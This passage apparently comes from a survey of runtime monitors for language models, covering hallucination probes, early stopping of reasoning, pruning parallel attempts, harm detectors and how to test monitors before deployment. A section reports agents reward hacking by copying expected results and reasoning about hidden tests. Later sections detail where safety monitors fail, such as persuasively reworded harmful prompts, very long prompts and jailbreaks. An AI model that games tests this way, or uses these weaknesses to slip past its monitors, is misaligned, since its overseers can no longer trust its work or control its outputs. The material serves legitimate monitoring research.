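| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% → 19% | 28% → 50% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 30% → 8% | 19% → 38% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% → 9% | 9% → 23% | 61% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% → 2% | 20% → 49% | 46% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% → 11% | 6% → 11% | 71% | 87% |

The stops removed most wrong answers, but also about half of the right ones, and more than half with some models. Even with the stops, half of the answers Llama-3.3-70B gave were wrong.

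A false-alarm rate of 55% is far above the 10% in the trivia test, which was easier in two ways. The researchers kept only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong in five attempts, which removed the doubtful cases. They also scored only the words of the answer itself, whereas any token in the response could trigger a stop in the SimpleQA experiment.

Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method is impractical for services whose users expect helpful answers. That depends on how often the model is wrong. On 100 SimpleQA questions, the monitor removes about 45 of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers and 12 of its right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as withholding a right one. In a service where 10% of answers are wrong, a monitor with the same error rates would remove about 8 wrong answers and 50 right ones from every 100,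 so a wrong answer would have to do about six times as much harm as withholding a right one.

Obeso and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes predicted invented answers from a model's activations before it had written anything. A service could use such a probe to decline a question or send it to a search tool without generating any of the answer. But a single score for the prompt can't show which detail of a long answer will be wrong.

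### False claims about real things

A sentence can be false even if every name in it is real. Obeso and colleagues examined a model output that attributed a treaty's failure in the US Senate to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. The senator and the Senate both exist, so if he did not cause the failure, the error is in the claimed causal connection.

Labels for names and dates are poorly suited to false connections. Claude only occasionally marked a whole clause as false. The median labelled phrase was five tokens long, and 90% had 13 or fewer, so the probe's training data contained few examples of false connections. The span-max loss also rewards the probe for finding one suspicious token, which a false connection may not contain. A streaming service may have shown the user most of the clause before it is complete enough to be false.

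Stopping a long answer because of one wrong clause is drastic. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has instead trained probes to find factual claims, classify them as true or false, and check whether the model's corrections and retractions succeeded. Correcting or retracting a false claim could save the rest of the answer, but the probe that checks the correction could miss a new mistake.

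### Mistakes in long reasoning

A model that reasons at length before answering may correct its own errors. For example, it might add 17 and 25, get 43, and use that total for five sentences before correcting it. Stopping at the wrong sum would discard reasoning that the model was going to fix, but if the model never corrects the sum, everything it generates afterward is wasted.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores for these two situations. A *step score* estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and a *prefix score* estimates whether errors have taken over the reasoning so far. In the example, the step score should be high only at the wrong sum. The prefix score should stay high until the correction, so it is the better basis for stopping.

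Both scores come from probes on activations. Averaging the activations over all the reasoning so far works poorly, because each new sentence changes the average less. Lu and colleagues average only over the current sentence. They give its last token about 2.7 times the weight of its first, because later tokens carry more information about the whole sentence. They trained the probes on more than 200,000 steps that Claude had labelled.

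The method's AUROC on individual steps was 0.88 for a Llama model, 0.87 for a Qwen model and 0.93 for a DeepSeek model. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy above 87%, but accuracy on steps ranged from 79% to 93%. The 93% was for the DeepSeek model, where only 14% of steps contained errors, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 86%. The method judged 78% of whole reasoning chains correctly as they unfolded.

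At a threshold of 0.5, the probes detected only about a third of the errors in the first third of the Llama model's reasoning, but more than 80% of those in the last third. A service most needs to catch early errors, because stopping near the end saves little computation.

Lu and colleagues attribute the low early rate to weaker evidence and to the rarity of early errors. The rarity may matter more, because the AUROC was higher in the early steps (about 0.89) than in the late ones (0.82). The probes ranked early steps well, but few of their scores reached 0.5. Lowering the threshold for early steps would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

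### Dropping unpromising attempts

A service can compare several attempts at the same question instead of judging each one alone. In *parallel thinking*, a model makes many attempts and returns the most common answer. This is accurate but takes a lot of computation. Raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, took 511 extra attempts per problem and 100 million extra tokens.

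Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, cut this cost with DeepConf, a method that drops attempts when the model's confidence falls. It computes confidence at each token from the k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ ln P(j)

The sum runs over those k tokens, and P(j) is the probability of token j. In the earlier example, where the model has written "18" and is choosing the end of the year, k can be 4. C is 3.46 if "90" has a probability of 97% and three other endings have 1% each, and 1.39 if all four have 25%. C is higher when the model strongly prefers one token because the alternatives then have very low probabilities.

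DeepConf averages C over the latest 2,048 tokens, so one uncertain word has almost no effect. For each new question, it works like this:

1. The model completes 16 attempts, and the software records the lowest average in each.
2. The software sets a threshold that the most confident attempts stayed above. The strict version uses the top 10% and the lenient version the top 90%.
3. The model makes further attempts, and the software stops any whose average falls below the threshold.
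4. The completed attempts vote, with more weight for the confident ones. Once enough of the vote agrees, or the limit on attempts is reached, the software returns the winning answer.

Each question has its own threshold, so difficulty alone doesn't trigger an alarm. The strict threshold is only a rough estimate, because the top 10% of 16 attempts is just one or two. A false alarm does little harm, since the other attempts can still produce the right answer, so the operator can use a much stricter threshold here than for a response that a user is already reading.

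DeepConf generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens than ordinary parallel thinking. Its best-known accuracy figure, 99.9% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, comes from a different experiment, which saved no tokens because every attempt ran to the end. That experiment took its final answers from a vote among only the most confident 10% of attempts, so it shows how useful confidence is for choosing between them.

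| | One attempt | Vote of all 512 | Vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |

Using confidence helped DeepSeek-8B greatly, made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, and lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B on one of the two competitions. Fu and colleagues warn that a vote among very few attempts can go wrong if the model is confidently biased towards a wrong answer. Keeping the most confident 90% of attempts is safer, but the gains are usually small.

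A trained detector can select attempts better than raw confidence can. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called STOP. After the first 2,048 tokens of each attempt, the software adds a special token, and a small trained module uses the cached activations to estimate the attempt's chance of success. The researchers created the training labels by sampling continuations of each opening (32, for example) and recording how many reached the right answer.

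In experiments with STOP, each model started 64 attempts per question and finished only the eight rated best. On AIME 2025, the average accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts was 71.0% without selection, 70.8% when raw confidence picked the eight, and 75.4% when STOP did. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 65.6%, 68.4% and 77.5%. STOP did better than raw confidence in all 20 combinations of model and test.

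The AIME runs used 72% fewer tokens with STOP, but almost any rule that keeps eight of 64 attempts would save about as much. The runs still used 191,000 tokens per question, about 131,000 of them to write the openings of the 64 attempts. Checking sooner would use fewer tokens on openings but give the detector less evidence.

Attempts can also share an opening. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) has the model write one path, finds promising places to branch, and samples alternatives from them. It was about as accurate as ordinary parallel thinking, with 7% to 30% fewer tokens and 38% to 57% less running time. Later branching points often led to much better attempts than early ones. *DeepLook* (2026) branches where confidence drops. Like DeepConf, it relies entirely on the model's own confidence, so it can't detect mistakes the model makes confidently.

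### Stopping once the answer is settled

All these methods drop reasoning that seems to be failing. A service may also want to save tokens by stopping reasoning that has succeeded, but it then risks stopping too soon. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, call a question *lost* if the model gives a wrong answer when stopped early but would have answered correctly after full reasoning.

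In one of their examples, Darrell and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens. At several points, the researchers made a copy of the unfinished reasoning and asked for an immediate answer:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
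| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, so the second half of the reasoning was unnecessary. But a rule that stopped when two trial answers agreed would have stopped after 128 tokens and returned 99, which is Allen's age now.

Dong and colleagues compare two ways of stopping. A fixed budget cuts off every question after the same number of tokens. Their learned rule, LearnStop, prompts the model for trial answers at up to 14 points and uses a small classifier to decide whether stopping is safe. The classifier's inputs are the model's confidence, whether the trial answers agree, the length of the reasoning, and how often words such as "wait" appear. For each method, they chose the setting that used the least compute while losing at most 5% of questions, with 95% confidence.

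They also tested HiddenStop, a linear classifier that reads one layer's activations at the same points and does not use trial answers. The table shows the share of tokens each method saved.

| | Fixed budget | LearnStop | HiddenStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | – |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500), Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond), Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | – |
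| Multiple-choice subjects (MMLU-Pro), Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |
| Multiple-choice subjects (MMLU-Pro), Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | – |

LearnStop saved an average of 22.7% across all 15 combinations of model and task, and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. LearnStop was clearly better for the Qwen3 models on mathematics, where its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points below that of full reasoning. The fixed budget saved more on MMLU-Pro with all four models.

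The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro largely because the models get 18% to 41% of the questions wrong even without a budget. Stopping early on those questions doesn't lower accuracy, and a fixed budget cuts off every long one. On GPQA-Diamond, the models also get many questions wrong, but they reach some right answers very late. A budget long enough to keep those answers saves little on the other questions, while LearnStop can stop the others early.

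Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement between trial answers, did worse than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations, even when the researchers could choose among four such rules. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer, its threshold must be very cautious to stay within the 5% limit, and the rule then rarely stops reasoning early. Evaluations of early-exit methods should therefore include a fixed budget as a baseline, as well as full reasoning.

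HiddenStop did about as well as the fixed budget on mathematics and worse on MMLU-Pro. Its AUROC was only 0.69 and 0.73 on the two tasks. Boppana and colleagues' probes saved many more tokens on the easier MMLU questions, but they did not have to meet this 5% limit. Average accuracy is also an easier standard to meet, because early stopping sometimes preserves a right answer that the model would later have abandoned, and these gains can offset right answers lost by stopping too soon.

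Reading activations is more useful when trial answers require more computation. If the service can reuse its cache, a trial answer takes only 4 to 11 tokens on average. If it has to process the earlier reasoning again for every trial, with those tokens priced at a quarter of the rate for new ones, LearnStop with 14 trials saves nothing. HiddenStop needs only one trial answer, when it stops, and still saved 9.5% on MATH-500, compared with 7.1% for the fixed budget. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget still saved more, at 22.5% compared with 14.7% for HiddenStop.

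When Dong and colleagues applied rules set on one task to another, both the fixed budget and LearnStop exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairings. Rules set on tasks with short reasoning were the riskiest. With Qwen3-8B, moving from school to competition mathematics raised losses to about 22% for both methods. Resetting the thresholds on the new task brought average losses back below 5% in every pairing.

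An operator can measure these losses only by letting the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers.

*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from activations. Its detector has about 20 million parameters and accumulates evidence over the whole response. It learns to recognise the point after the first correct solution, and its training data includes attempts that start wrong and then recover, so that it doesn't simply stop after the first attempt. When the detector's score passes 0.5, the software goes back to the end of a sentence or line and prompts the model for a final answer.

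Across five models and five tests, ROM shortened responses by 28% to 77% and maintained or improved accuracy in 22 of 25 cases. The detector added less than 0.5% to the time per token. A larger detector with more specific labels may explain part of ROM's advantage over HiddenStop, but the test conditions also helped. Every response was limited to 8,192 tokens, and with that limit Qwen3-8B answered 37.9% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly without ROM. Dong and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens of reasoning and measured 61.1% for the same model. Some of ROM's accuracy gains therefore probably come from making the model answer before it runs out of tokens. None of the ten methods compared with ROM used a fixed token budget.

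### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An AI agent can appear to complete a task without doing it. For example, an agent told to fix a program to pass a set of tests may find the expected results and copy them instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this *reward hacking* because training rewards the agent for passing the tests rather than for doing the work the tests are meant to check.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, varying across three open models and three sets of agent tasks. The examples include copying solutions from memory against instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. The rate therefore depends on which of these behaviours count as cheating.

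Goodfire found an internal signal by comparing the average activations on simple made-up examples of code. The difference gives a direction, and a new token scores high if its activations point that way. In ordinary internet text, the signal was strongest in passages about gaming a measurement, such as one on computers designed to do well only in speed tests. This suggests the signal reflects the idea of cheating and not just features of the code examples. Goodfire's probes also caught cheating that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning.

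Goodfire names pausing a run as one possible use of the alarms and says research on such responses is under way, but it did not report using the alarms to stop or retry work. Retrying could be a poor choice when an agent cheats this often. Frequent alarms on the same task may also mean that the task is impossible or its tests are faulty. Goodfire suggests using the probes to find such tasks and fix them before training continues.

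An earlier signal might let a service act before the cheating starts. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies an internal state that precedes cheating, using messages such as one telling the agent that its fix has failed the tests yet again. The researchers identified the state without any examples of cheating, then changed the activations and found that the state helps cause it. A service that detected this state could give the agent more help or let it report that it can't do the task.

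Another option is to change the activations while the agent works. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any of the model's own cheating as training data. After further training had made cheating more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it and showed where it occurred. Qu then used the same internal representation to steer the model as it wrote, which reduced cheating while keeping successful honest answers. Because steering lets the run continue, the agent need not lose its earlier work after a false alarm.

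## Testing a monitor before relying on it

Qu's monitor still worked after further training changed the model, but an operator can't assume another monitor would. Published results often come from tests on complete responses similar to the training data, without a set alarm threshold or any action after an alarm. The checks below start with one that needs only scores and labels a developer may already have, and end with a trial in which alarms change the output.

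### Detection at the chosen threshold

A monitor can have a high AUROC and catch no bad requests. Suppose every bad request scores above 94% of good requests and below the other 6%, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. If the operator sets the threshold so that only 5% of good requests raise an alarm, every bad request scores below it.

Gao's test on high-stakes requests shows a milder version of this. Three monitors scored the same requests, with thresholds set to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%.

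| What the monitor reads | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |

The AUROCs differ by less than 0.02, but at the 5% limit the best monitor caught 26 percentage points more of the requests than the worst. At the 10% limit, the activation monitor caught slightly fewer requests than the text monitor despite its higher AUROC. Gao had decided in advance that a usable monitor should catch at least 80% of the requests at both limits, and none did.

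The choice of threshold can also affect how a developer should train the monitor. For a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, Gao tried a training objective that rewards good ranking only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. In a similar attempt aimed at the 5% limit, detection dropped from 72% to 57%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so the findings suggest only that the method may be worth testing.

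A service that allows retries should also test its monitor with retries. In Gao's test on agents that might obey instructions hidden in a tool's output, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% limit when each task had one attempt. With ten attempts per task, it caught 2 of 38. The threshold has to be higher with ten attempts because any of them can raise a false alarm. The samples are small, and all ten attempts ran even if an early one raised an alarm, so these results don't estimate how the monitor would perform in a real retry loop. But they show that a detection rate measured on single attempts can greatly overstate the rate for a service that allows several.

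### When the alarm comes

A detection rate includes alarms that come too late to be useful. De Negri and colleagues designed a test called PREWARN to measure timing for any failure with a marked onset. It has three steps:

1. Set the threshold on validation responses, at the error rate the service can accept.
2. Run the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold.
3. Compare the alarms with the onset in each failing response.

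One measure from the last step is *warning coverage*, the share of tokens flagged in a set window before the failure begins, here 256 tokens. Another is the *early-warning rate*, the share of detected failures in which the first alarm comes before the failure begins. Suppose a response starts to repeat itself at token 1,000. If the monitor first fires at token 850 and flags 64 of the 256 tokens before the repetition, the response counts toward the early-warning rate, with a lead of 150 tokens and warning coverage of 25%.

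De Negri and colleagues tested the method on repetition loops. Three open models each wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the loops and where they began. People who checked its labels on the test responses confirmed at least 97% of the loops but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of them, so the first token of even a fairly obvious failure can be hard to identify.

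On Apertus, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. The length-limit rule described earlier had an almost perfect AUROC but no warning coverage.

AUROC doesn't reflect these differences because it uses only the highest score in each response, regardless of its position. To demonstrate this, the researchers altered the probes' scores in two ways. One version shuffled the scores within each response, which spread high scores throughout the text. The other kept the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. Neither changed a response's highest score, so the AUROC and threshold stayed the same. With false alarms limited to 1%, the first alarm came before the loop in about 95% of detected failures in the shuffled version and in 1% to 2% in the other version.

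With real scores and a 5% limit, the results depended heavily on the model. The probes in this table read the model's unaltered activations. The untrained rules check for repeated text or unusually confident predictions.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning rate, probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early-warning rate, best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Early-warning rate, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
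| Warning coverage, probe | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| Median first alarm, probe | 172 tokens before the loop | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

Random alarms sometimes come before a loop by chance, so they are the right baseline for the early-warning rate. The probes for Apertus and Llama clearly beat this baseline, while Mistral's beat it only slightly.

That probe can still save computation. Mistral's loops typically ran for about 3,700 tokens before reaching the length limit, so stopping one after 108 tokens would avoid about 97% of the waste. The same delay would be much more serious if the model were writing harmful instructions, because the user could read the first 108 tokens unless the service held them back.

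Even the good results may partly reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after most healthy responses had ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that a response was long. Comparing failing and healthy responses at the same token position would show how much of the probe's performance comes from length.

Delays from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers treat early alarms differently. De Negri and colleagues note that Qwen3Guard's developers count an alarm as correct only if it falls within the first unsafe sentence. *Predict, Don't React* accepts any alarm up to the end of that sentence, and Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. An alarm 50 tokens early would therefore count as correct only in *Predict, Don't React*.

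Medical warning systems have had similar problems. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 across all its predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians ordered the first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model may have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

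### Cheaper ways to get the same result

A probe may detect something the language model already acts on. If the model was going to refuse a request anyway, an alarm on that request prevents nothing. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) therefore treats each model's refusals as a monitor and compares probes with them.

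The researchers tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. Most were reworded to make the harmful ones look more innocent and the harmless ones more suspicious. Some harmful prompts used slang or misspellings, and others gave a respectable reason for the request. The models refused about 4.5% of the harmless prompts. For each model, they set every other detector's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as that model had refused.

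| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median over models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Best classifier on sentence embeddings | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 40% |

Latent Guard is a published detector that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. The word-count classifier, which uses only the words and pairs of words in a prompt, had an AUROC of 0.75. This was higher than the AUROC of Latent Guard read at the end of the request, in every model. *Sentence embeddings* are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a small, widely available model can compute them.

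Reading Latent Guard just before the reply gave the best result. Its advantage over refusals was smaller than the table suggests, since the median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points. Much of that gain also followed the model's decision to refuse. To show this, Mishra and colleagues took prompts that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse. Let π_A be the chance that A's detector gives a higher score to a prompt A refused than to one A answered, and let π_B be the same for B. On these prompts, whatever A refused, B answered. If both detectors measured only the prompt and gave identical scores, π_A might be 0.7, but π_B would then have to be 0.3. The measure

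Π = π_A + π_B − 1

would be zero. It is positive if each detector follows its own model's decisions.

Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 versions of the detectors, and every version that clearly beat the refusals also followed the model's decision.

Such a detector can catch requests that a model nearly refuses, but not those it readily answers. In one example, a prompt asked about creating fraudulent documents and said the information was necessary for fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B explained how people fabricate invoices, and neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3 flagged the prompt.

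The number of harmful prompts a monitor flags that the model would have answered is more informative than the total number it flags. Of every 100 harmful prompts, a typical model refused 32, and Latent Guard flagged about 30 of those. It also flagged about 12 of the 68 that the model answered. Only those 12 flags could have prevented harm, and many of them probably didn't, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a separate check of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

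This study measured detection on prompts rather than partial outputs, so its detection rates don't apply to monitors that read a response as it is generated. Those monitors have more evidence, including whether the model has started to comply. The comparison still makes sense for them, and an operator should check how many alarms occur on responses in which the model was already refusing.

For checking partial outputs, the obvious alternative to a probe is a separate guard model that reads the text. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes on Qwen2.5-32B with two such guards. The streaming test used 346 harmful and 172 safe responses to two standard jailbreaks, and each monitor checked the growing text every 32 characters. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of safe responses.

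| Monitor | AUROC, complete responses | Harmful responses caught during streaming | Safe responses flagged during streaming | Median first alarm, share of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, highest 16-token average | 0.971 | 91% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.982 | 91% | 8.1% | 29% |
| Probe, learned weights | 0.965 | 82% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Probe, latest token only | 0.972 | 62% | 14.5% | 26% |
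| Fine-tuned guard, 7 billion parameters | 0.995 | 58% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters | 0.996 | 95% | 5.8% | 3% |

The two guards were almost equal on complete responses, but only Qwen3Guard, built for streaming, worked well on partial ones. The fine-tuned guard was trained on complete responses. An operator who chose a monitor by its AUROC on complete responses could easily have picked the one that caught the fewest harmful responses during streaming.

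Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful responses than the best probe and fired much earlier, while the probe raised fewer false alarms and used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation. The difference in false alarms is uncertain because the counts are small. The probe flagged 3 safe responses (1.7%) and Qwen3Guard flagged 10 (5.8%). The researchers had only 28 safe responses for setting the streaming thresholds. The positions in the last column don't show whether the alarm came before the harmful text, because the researchers did not mark where that text began.

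Their test on complete responses shows why false alarms need to be measured on new data. At thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe responses, the four probes flagged 10% to 19%, while the guards flagged about 6%. The thresholds were set on only 51 safe responses, so some error was likely, though probably not enough to explain a rate of 19%. De Negri and colleagues calibrated on ten responses to each of 364 prompts, and their probes flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of new healthy responses at the same 5% limit.

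### New topics, longer prompts and different wording

Testing a monitor only on data similar to its training data can miss large weaknesses. When Mishra and colleagues used new prompts from the same sources as the training examples, every activation detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's AUROC at the end of the request fell to 0.62. Training it on 20 times as many examples per class raised the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65.

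Some kinds of rewording do much more damage than others. The models refused 65% of harmful prompts reworded with slang, technical terms, misspellings or similar changes, but only 5% of those with a persuasive justification. Persuasive wording also lowered Latent Guard's AUROC on every model, by 0.10 to 0.37. A linear probe on activations at the end of the request, trained on 2,000 examples per class, mostly avoided this drop, but classifiers trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples did not. This was the clearest advantage of using those activations, and averaging over all prompts would have hidden it.

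The harmless prompts in a test set need as much variety as the harmful ones. One test prompt asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the request. Gemma-3-12B refused it.

Researchers set a linear probe's threshold using only harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The probe then caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused. But it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused 4% of them. The harmless examples used to set the threshold should therefore include every kind of difficult prompt the service expects, in realistic proportions.

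To measure how well a monitor handles unfamiliar cases, a developer has to keep some kinds of data out of both training and threshold-setting. In their study of hacking requests, Kramár and colleagues trained their main probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and chose thresholds using only short prompts. They kept very long prompts, published jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks for the final test, where they found that the simplest probe failed on very long prompts. An operator should test at the longest length the service allows, with the bad content at different positions.

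A test can be too easy if it repeats examples from the training data. In a public dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 distinct test requests also appeared in the official training data. Removing them made little difference here. The combined monitor caught 71% of the bad cases at the 5% limit, down from 72%.

On subjects it wasn't trained on, a monitor can detect as many failures as before but detect them later. De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on competitive programming and medical reasoning, which they had left out of training. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1%, and the probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop. But the early-warning rate fell from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral. An operator who measured only detections and false alarms would have missed this drop.

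Some probes hold up better. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which a model links a piece of information in the prompt to the wrong entity. The researchers trained a probe to detect these errors, then tested it without retraining on new vocabulary, new distracting text and a different amount of competing information. Under each change, the probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. With two changes at once, this was true in five.

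Using a probe on text from another model is a harder test. When Guan and colleagues ran responses written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model through the 32-billion-parameter model, their best probe caught 77% of harmful responses instead of 91%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.7% to 8.3%. The larger model also has to process the text solely to produce activations, which removes the probe's main advantage.

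An update to the model can change how many harmful answers a monitor has to catch. Guan and colleagues gave three models safety training, after which one jailbreak succeeded 2.7% of the time on average. Further training on harmless instructions raised this to 43.6%. With the same detection rate, a monitor would then miss about 16 times as many harmful answers. The operator should therefore repeat the tests after every update, including updates unrelated to safety.

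People who try to evade a monitor may find failures that these tests miss, so a service that expects such users also needs skilled attackers to test its monitor.

### What happens to the final output

A monitor can pass all of these checks and still make the service worse. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that predicts when an AI agent is about to fail. The model had an AUROC of 0.94, but intervening based on its predictions lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly changed another's.

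An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let q be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let r be the chance that intervening rescues a failing run, and b the chance that it breaks a successful one. The change in the success rate is

q × d × r − (1 − q) × f × b

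Suppose a monitor detects 80% of failing runs and raises false alarms on 20% of successful ones. Suppose also that intervening after an alarm rescues 10% of the runs that would have failed but breaks 50% of those that would have succeeded. If 10% of tasks would fail without intervention, intervening lowers the success rate by 8.2 percentage points. If 90% would fail, intervening raises the success rate by 6.2 points. Ordinary tests of a monitor measure its detection and false alarm rates, but not how often the intervention rescues or breaks a run.

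The published results fit this pattern. On tasks that the agents usually completed, interventions lowered the success rate by 0 to 26 percentage points. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents usually failed, interventions raised it by 2.8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot with 50 tasks before any full deployment. A pilot of this size can reveal severe harm, since a 26-point loss would be 13 tasks out of 50. It is less useful for confirming a small benefit, because a gain of 2.8 points would be only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance.

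Guan and colleagues also measured what happened after the monitor flagged a response. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training, so that half of its responses to two jailbreaks were harmful. They tried both replacing each flagged response with a refusal and telling the model to rewrite it to be safe.

| | No monitor | Refuse | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks | 50.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
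| Refusals of harmless prompts | 10.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% |

Refusing and rewriting each removed more than 90% of the harmful answers, with very few extra refusals. The two actions differed by only one of the 250 harmless prompts. Rewriting was less reliable with other models. The system acted only on finished responses, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model supplied the activations, so this test doesn't show what stopping early would save. These rates also don't measure the quality of the rewritten answers.

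To judge a complete system, an operator needs at least five measurements, and researchers have made each of them in some form:

| Measurement | What to count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs delivered | Bad final answers per 1,000 requests, including those accepted after a retry | Guan and colleagues counted harmful answers, and Wu and colleagues counted captions with invented objects |
| Good outputs lost | Requests that would have had a good answer but ended with a refusal, a bad answer or none | Obeso and colleagues counted right answers lost to abstention, and Dong and colleagues those lost to early stopping |
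| Tokens spent | All tokens, including discarded drafts and the monitor's own checks | Zhao and colleagues counted the tokens used for both writing and checking |
| Delay | Time until the first useful text and until the end, for slow requests as well as typical ones | Zhang, Chi and colleagues timed the first useful token after resets |
| Quality after resampling | How good and complete the new output is compared with the original | Wu and colleagues measured how many real objects the rewritten captions mentioned |

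These have to come from the same run, because improving one can worsen another. In the uneven service described earlier, allowing one retry produced more good answers and more bad ones, even though the monitor had not changed.

Many studies test a monitor without measuring the effects of acting on its alarms. De Negri and colleagues have not yet used their alarms to stop or resample a response, and Gao did not measure the cost of blocking a request or having a person review it. Their results help an operator choose a monitor, but not decide whether to act on its alarms.

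To check whether a live service's alarms are correct, the operator can sometimes let a stopped response continue on the server, hidden from the user, and have a reviewer judge the result. If the service resampled, the reviewer can compare the completed original with the replacement without knowing which is which. For false alarms, this comparison shows how much quality the user lost.

Misses are harder to sample. In the earlier example of a million responses, only about 0.03% of those that raised no alarm were bad, so someone who read 10,000 of them at random would find about three. The operator therefore needs to run the complete system on prompts known to produce bad outputs and count how many of those outputs get through.

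The judge in all these tests should be independent of the monitor. If the same classifier accepts responses and then grades them, every bad output it missed will count as a success.
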